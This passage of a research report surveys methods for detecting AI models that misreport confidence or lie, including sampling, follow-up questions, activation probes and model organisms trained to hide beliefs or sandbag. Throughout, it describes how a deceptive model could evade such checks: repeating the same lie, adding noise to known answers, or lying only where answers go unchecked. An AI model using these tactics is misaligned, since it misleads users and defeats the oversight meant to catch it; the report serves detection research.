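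But the chatbot only needs to claim 70% to pass the threshold. That exaggeration adds just 0.01 to its average Brier score, so the chatbot loses one point even if the clinic checks every reply. Checking would not deter it unless the clinic also raised the penalty. Jain and Perchet likewise must assume a high penalty for failing the calibration test, because their expert might otherwise prefer to fail. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a related difficulty, that an audit is less likely to detect a small misreport than a large one.

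It isn't obvious what would penalize a language model. Earlier experiments showed that rewarding accurate confidence during training can change how a model reports its confidence. After training, a bad score would deter a model only if it cared about consequences such as being retrained or withdrawn.

The choice of replies to check is just as important. If the pharmacist checks only replies that score below 0.7, the clinic never learns the results for the replies that passed, which include every lie that worked. The clinic also needs to check a random sample of accepted replies. Even then, if five of 1,000 accepted replies are deceptive, a random 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of them. The pharmacist would also probably mistake a deceptive reply for an ordinary error.

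### Answers that are too accurate

A track record can also expose a model that claims to be less certain than it is, as Mythos Preview did when it widened an interval around a number it had already seen. If a model repeatedly submitted answers it already knew as estimates with 95% intervals, its errors would be zero, while an honest model's errors should usually be about as large as its intervals suggest.

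If those errors follow a normal distribution, the interval extends about two standard deviations on each side of the estimate. In the earlier example, the known answer is 0.917 and the range is 0.88 to 0.95, so one standard deviation is about 0.018. An honest estimate would land within a tenth of a standard deviation of the known answer, or about 0.002, only 8% of the time.

| Estimates in a row within 0.1 standard deviations of the truth | Chance if the model is honest |
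|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.05% |
| 10 | about 1 in 100 billion |

One very accurate estimate is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong with the intervals, but ten in a row would be overwhelming evidence if the errors are independent. They might not be if all ten estimates came from the same data.

Counting how often the intervals contain the true value would work much worse. An honest model's 95% intervals would contain all ten true values about 60% of the time, so a perfect record would look normal. The overseer has to measure how far each estimate is from the truth.

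Even overwhelming evidence that the intervals are too wide doesn't show that the model is deceptive, because an honest but overly cautious model would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, the overseer could compare questions whose answers might have leaked with similar questions whose answers could not have. A cautious model's intervals should be too wide on both.

A careful model could avoid detection by adding random errors to the answers it knows, sized to match its stated confidence. Its record would then look exactly like an honest model's. Its estimates would also be no more accurate than it claimed, so a reader would be misled about how the model produced them but not about how far to trust them. A model that always missed by the same small amount would be easier to catch, because an honest model's record should include some larger errors.

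### The need for checkable answers

All these methods require someone to find out which answers are right. That may take seconds for a mathematics problem, but the results of advice on a patient's treatment or a company's strategy may take years to appear, and may not show whether the advice was good.

If a model can identify which questions someone is likely to check, it can report its confidence honestly on those and mislead on the rest. An excellent record on exam questions would then be little evidence that its stated confidence in medical advice is honest. Having experts check randomly chosen replies from real use makes it harder for the model to predict when a lie would go unchecked, but the experts must be able to recognise wrong answers.

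Checking results doesn't expose sandbagging either, since a model that writes "0% sure" under every deliberately wrong answer gets the best possible Brier score.

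## Which signals beyond the wording are harder to fake?

A model's internal signals are probably harder to fake than its wording, but detectors that use them still miss many lies. Repeated sampling, which needs only text, is good at exposing guesses but fails if a model tells the same lie every time. In one of the most careful tests so far, a judge that read the models' reasoning detected lies better than detectors based on token probabilities or activations.

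### Asking the same question many times

A model that is guessing will often change its answer when someone asks again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure of uncertainty. They sample several answers, usually ten, and group the ones that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If p is the share of answers in a group, then:

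semantic entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum covers all the groups. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. If six of ten answers named G12C and four named G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.97. If all ten agreed, it would be 0.

Access to a model's internal states doesn't guarantee a better monitor. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, and a version that needs only text did about as well. A classifier trained on the models' internal states reached 0.69, and it did worse on questions from a different dataset than the one it was trained on.

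Sampling also works on somewhat newer models. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) sampled five answers to each question from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured how much the final answers varied. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.80, depending on the model.

Neither method can detect a consistent falsehood. Farquhar and colleagues state that theirs doesn't cover errors a model repeats every time, or cases where it lies to gain a reward. If the clinic's chatbot writes "Yes, ibuprofen is fine" ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0 and the monitor treats the answer as certain. A deceptive model can therefore defeat repeated sampling by telling the same lie each time, which is easy if every copy of the model knows the right answer and has the same goal.

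Elaborate lies would be harder to keep consistent. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a passage into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and have the model answer those questions afresh. If a chatbot invented a clinical trial, separate copies would probably disagree about the date or the number of patients. A model that lied in only some of its answers to a question would also contradict itself. Sampling therefore puts some pressure on a deceptive model to keep its lies short and repeat them reliably.

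### Follow-up questions

An overseer can also question the model about its answer, as Asad and colleagues did when they asked models to rate their own answers. But a model that lied the first time could also lie when questioned.

Some detectors avoid relying on the wording of a model's reply by using the token probabilities behind it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a method that Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023. It asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspicious answer and records how much more probable "yes" was than "no" for each one. A classifier trained on honest and dishonest conversations then looks for a pattern in the 50 numbers. Pacchiardi and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal.

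To defeat this method, a model would have to respond to all 50 questions as it would have after an honest answer, without knowing which differences the classifier had learned. That seems much harder than choosing a confident tone. But the method needs token probabilities, which most customers can't see.

### Token probabilities and activations

Token probabilities can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in the wording. Suppose a chatbot is about to write either "safe" or "unsafe", and it gives "safe" a probability of 0.55. It is almost as likely to write "unsafe", even if the finished sentence sounds certain.

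But these probabilities describe what the model is about to write, which may differ from what it believes. A chatbot that has decided to lie might give "safe" a probability of 0.99. Token probabilities therefore share the main weakness of repeated sampling, which draws its answers from those same probabilities.

Token probabilities work better as a signal when combined with a follow-up question. Asked "Did you respond truthfully?", a model may always write "Yes" but give "No" a higher probability when it has lied than when it has told the truth. To hide this, the model would have to produce the same probabilities in both cases.

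An activation probe is trained on labelled examples to detect internal patterns that accompany lies. A model has less direct control over its activations than over its words, so a lie would be harder to hide from a probe than from a monitor that judges wording. A model could still defeat a probe, especially if developers trained the model against one.

### Small gains on honest mistakes

When a model isn't being deceptive, probes of its hidden states predict its errors better than its text does, but often only slightly. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared the two on two small Qwen models solving hard mathematics problems. Their text-based classifier used eleven features of the reasoning trace, such as sentence length and how often the model checked or abandoned a step. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 on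 the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger one, while the probe reached 0.81 on both.

The difference was statistically reliable but smaller than 0.05, the minimum gain the researchers had set in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved on the text features alone, so the probe contained some information that those features lacked.

The probe also did badly on wrong answers from traces in which a single bad step had ruined an attempt that could have succeeded. On the larger model, it gave 81% of these answers at least an even chance of being right.

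Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, studied a different kind of unreliability, where irrelevant details change a model's confidence. In one physics problem, the model had to calculate the kinetic energy of a moving object, and the text also mentioned the laboratory's irrelevant floor area. When they changed the area from 10 to 80 square metres, a small Qwen model still gave the right answer, 36 joules, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by about 64%. They then tried to predict which problems would cause a large drop.

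| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Language model acting as a judge | 0.48 |
| Classifier reading the model's reasoning | 0.60 |
| Classifier reading the words of the problem | 0.65 |
| Comparison of the model's outputs on two versions | 0.67 |
| Token entropy | 0.73 |
| Activation probe | 0.76 |

Here, token entropy clearly did better than reading the text, as it did in Mason and Anand's tests on invented answers. With only 135 problems, the probe's lead over token entropy was too small to distinguish from chance. Adding activations to a combination of the other signals raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but that gain could also have been due to chance.

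The results concern sensitivity to irrelevant details, not wrong answers, so they can't be compared directly with those of Subhnil and colleagues. Both experiments also used small models. The experiments suggest that token probabilities already provide much of what a probe would, at least for a model that isn't trying to hide anything.

### Lies on request and lies from training

To test a lie detector, researchers need to know when a model is lying, which is hard to establish. If they train a model to say that the sky is green, the model may come to believe this, or it may produce the sentence automatically. In either case, a detector that doesn't flag the sentence hasn't missed a lie. When Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models that others had trained to deceive, they found little evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said.

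They therefore ran two kinds of test. In one, they prompted 31 publicly downloadable models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They used only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the truth. Half of the prompts that asked for lies also told the model to stick to its story if challenged. Detectors generally did better on more capable models.

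The other test used 13 model organisms trained to hide something without being prompted to. One believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it chose the feminine form "contente". Another deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English, but not in other languages, and denied it.

The researchers looked for the hidden belief in each model's reasoning and discarded conversations where it didn't clearly appear. They also tested whether some of the beliefs affected unfamiliar tasks. The model organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% to 78% of new situations, depending on the underlying model. Those that underperformed in mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

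The table compares median results for lies on request with those for the model organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reading the answer | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe reading the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
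| Token probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

All three detectors got much worse, and two of them were barely better than guessing. Part of the problem was that the thresholds, each set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, transferred badly to the model organisms. The probe that read the answer still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, so a better threshold might recover some of its accuracy.

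The detectors also failed for different reasons. When a prompt, rather than training, made a model hide its belief about gender, the probe that read the reply to "did you lie?" still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training the model to lie seems to have caused that probe's decline. The other two detectors did badly even on the prompted version, so they may have struggled with this kind of lie however it arose.

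A language model that judged the written reasoning and the answer did best on the model organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, so internal signals are not always better than text. But the comparison favoured the judge, because the researchers had kept only conversations in which the reasoning revealed the belief. For example, one organism wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it.

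The judge's advantage would shrink or disappear if a model lied without writing down what it knew. Customers who see only final answers or summaries don't have that advantage. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may help as one part of an audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They didn't test any models trained to evade the detectors, so even these results may be too optimistic.

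Small errors can greatly change results in this field. The probe that reads the answer comes from earlier work, which reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated that work and corrected how the threshold was set, the detection rate fell to 73%.

### A probe trained on more lies

Training probes on a larger and more varied set of examples makes them considerably better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. Their most flexible probe reads six layers of the network at every token of the last exchange, whereas the "did you lie?" probe reads one layer at a single token.

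In a test on seven of the model organisms that Cooney and colleagues had built, the median AUROC was 0.94, compared with the 0.75 they had reported for their own probe. The two figures aren't fully comparable because they come from different sets of questions and partly different models. The conversations also still included the model's written reasoning, so the activations could have reflected a plan that the model had spelled out.

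With the reasoning removed and an eighth organism added, the median was 0.91, but the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked "Did you respond truthfully?" did just as well. At a false alarm rate of 2%, each method caught about 40% of the lies from a typical organism, compared with about 2% for guessing.

The eighth organism shows that internal signals can reveal lies that the text doesn't. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computing power, but only when its instructions said that the user was an enterprise customer. It told every user that it had no hidden goal. With enterprise customers this was a lie, and the probe flagged 94% of those denials at a false alarm rate of 2%. A monitor that read only the denials would have had little evidence of lying, because a model with no hidden goal would write the same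 thing.

With free users, the same model had no such goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. That low rate is arguably correct, but it means that if auditors question a model when its hidden goal isn't active, even a good probe may not flag its denial.

A probe's accuracy also depends on what the model recognises about itself. For the organism that underperformed in mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation already included a mathematics question and the organism's own deliberately wrong answer. The researchers suggest that without this example, the model may not have believed it had a hidden goal.

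Probes did well on agents too. In SHADE-Arena, the collection of computer tasks with secret side jobs, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was much larger at a false alarm rate of 1%. For one large Qwen agent, the best probe's detection rate on steps taken after the side job began was at least 25 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on another leading model.

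A secret instruction in the prompt told these agents to do the side job. The text monitor couldn't see that instruction, but the probe could have picked up traces of it in the activations. That can't explain the whole result, because the harmless steps included earlier ones from the same runs, which had the same instruction. For the Qwen agent, a probe that recognised only the instruction would have had an AUROC of about 0.83. But a model that acted on its own goal would have no such instruction, and its activations might look different when it lied.

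### What a probe adds to a text monitor

The value of adding a probe to a text monitor depends on how many lies it catches that the text monitor misses. Suppose the text monitor catches 80 of 100 lies. A probe that catches 70 lies, all of them among those 80, adds nothing. A weaker probe that catches only 30 lies is more useful if 12 of them are among the 20 that the text monitor missed. The false alarm rate has to be the same with and without the probe for the comparison to be fair, because reviewing everything that either monitor flags usually means reviewing more honest answers.

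Parrack and colleagues (2025) tested probes by comparing a text monitor that could see a probe's scores with the same monitor without them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that the scores helped only slightly. On one dataset, where the visible text was enough to tell whether an answer was true, the scores made the monitor worse.

Denamganaï's explanation is that if a monitor already reads the whole conversation, access to activations can improve on an ideal reader's judgement only where the conversation doesn't settle the question. A monitor with a drug reference can tell without a probe that the advice about ibuprofen is wrong, but it might need one to tell whether the chatbot knew that, since a mistaken chatbot and a deceptive one can write the same sentence.

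Probes can also help where the text alone would be enough for an expert, because real monitors can miss what an expert would notice. They helped with the fake answers to harmful requests that fooled eight automated judges. In the sandbagging audit, probes were more informative to the auditors than the models' outputs, though not reliably so.
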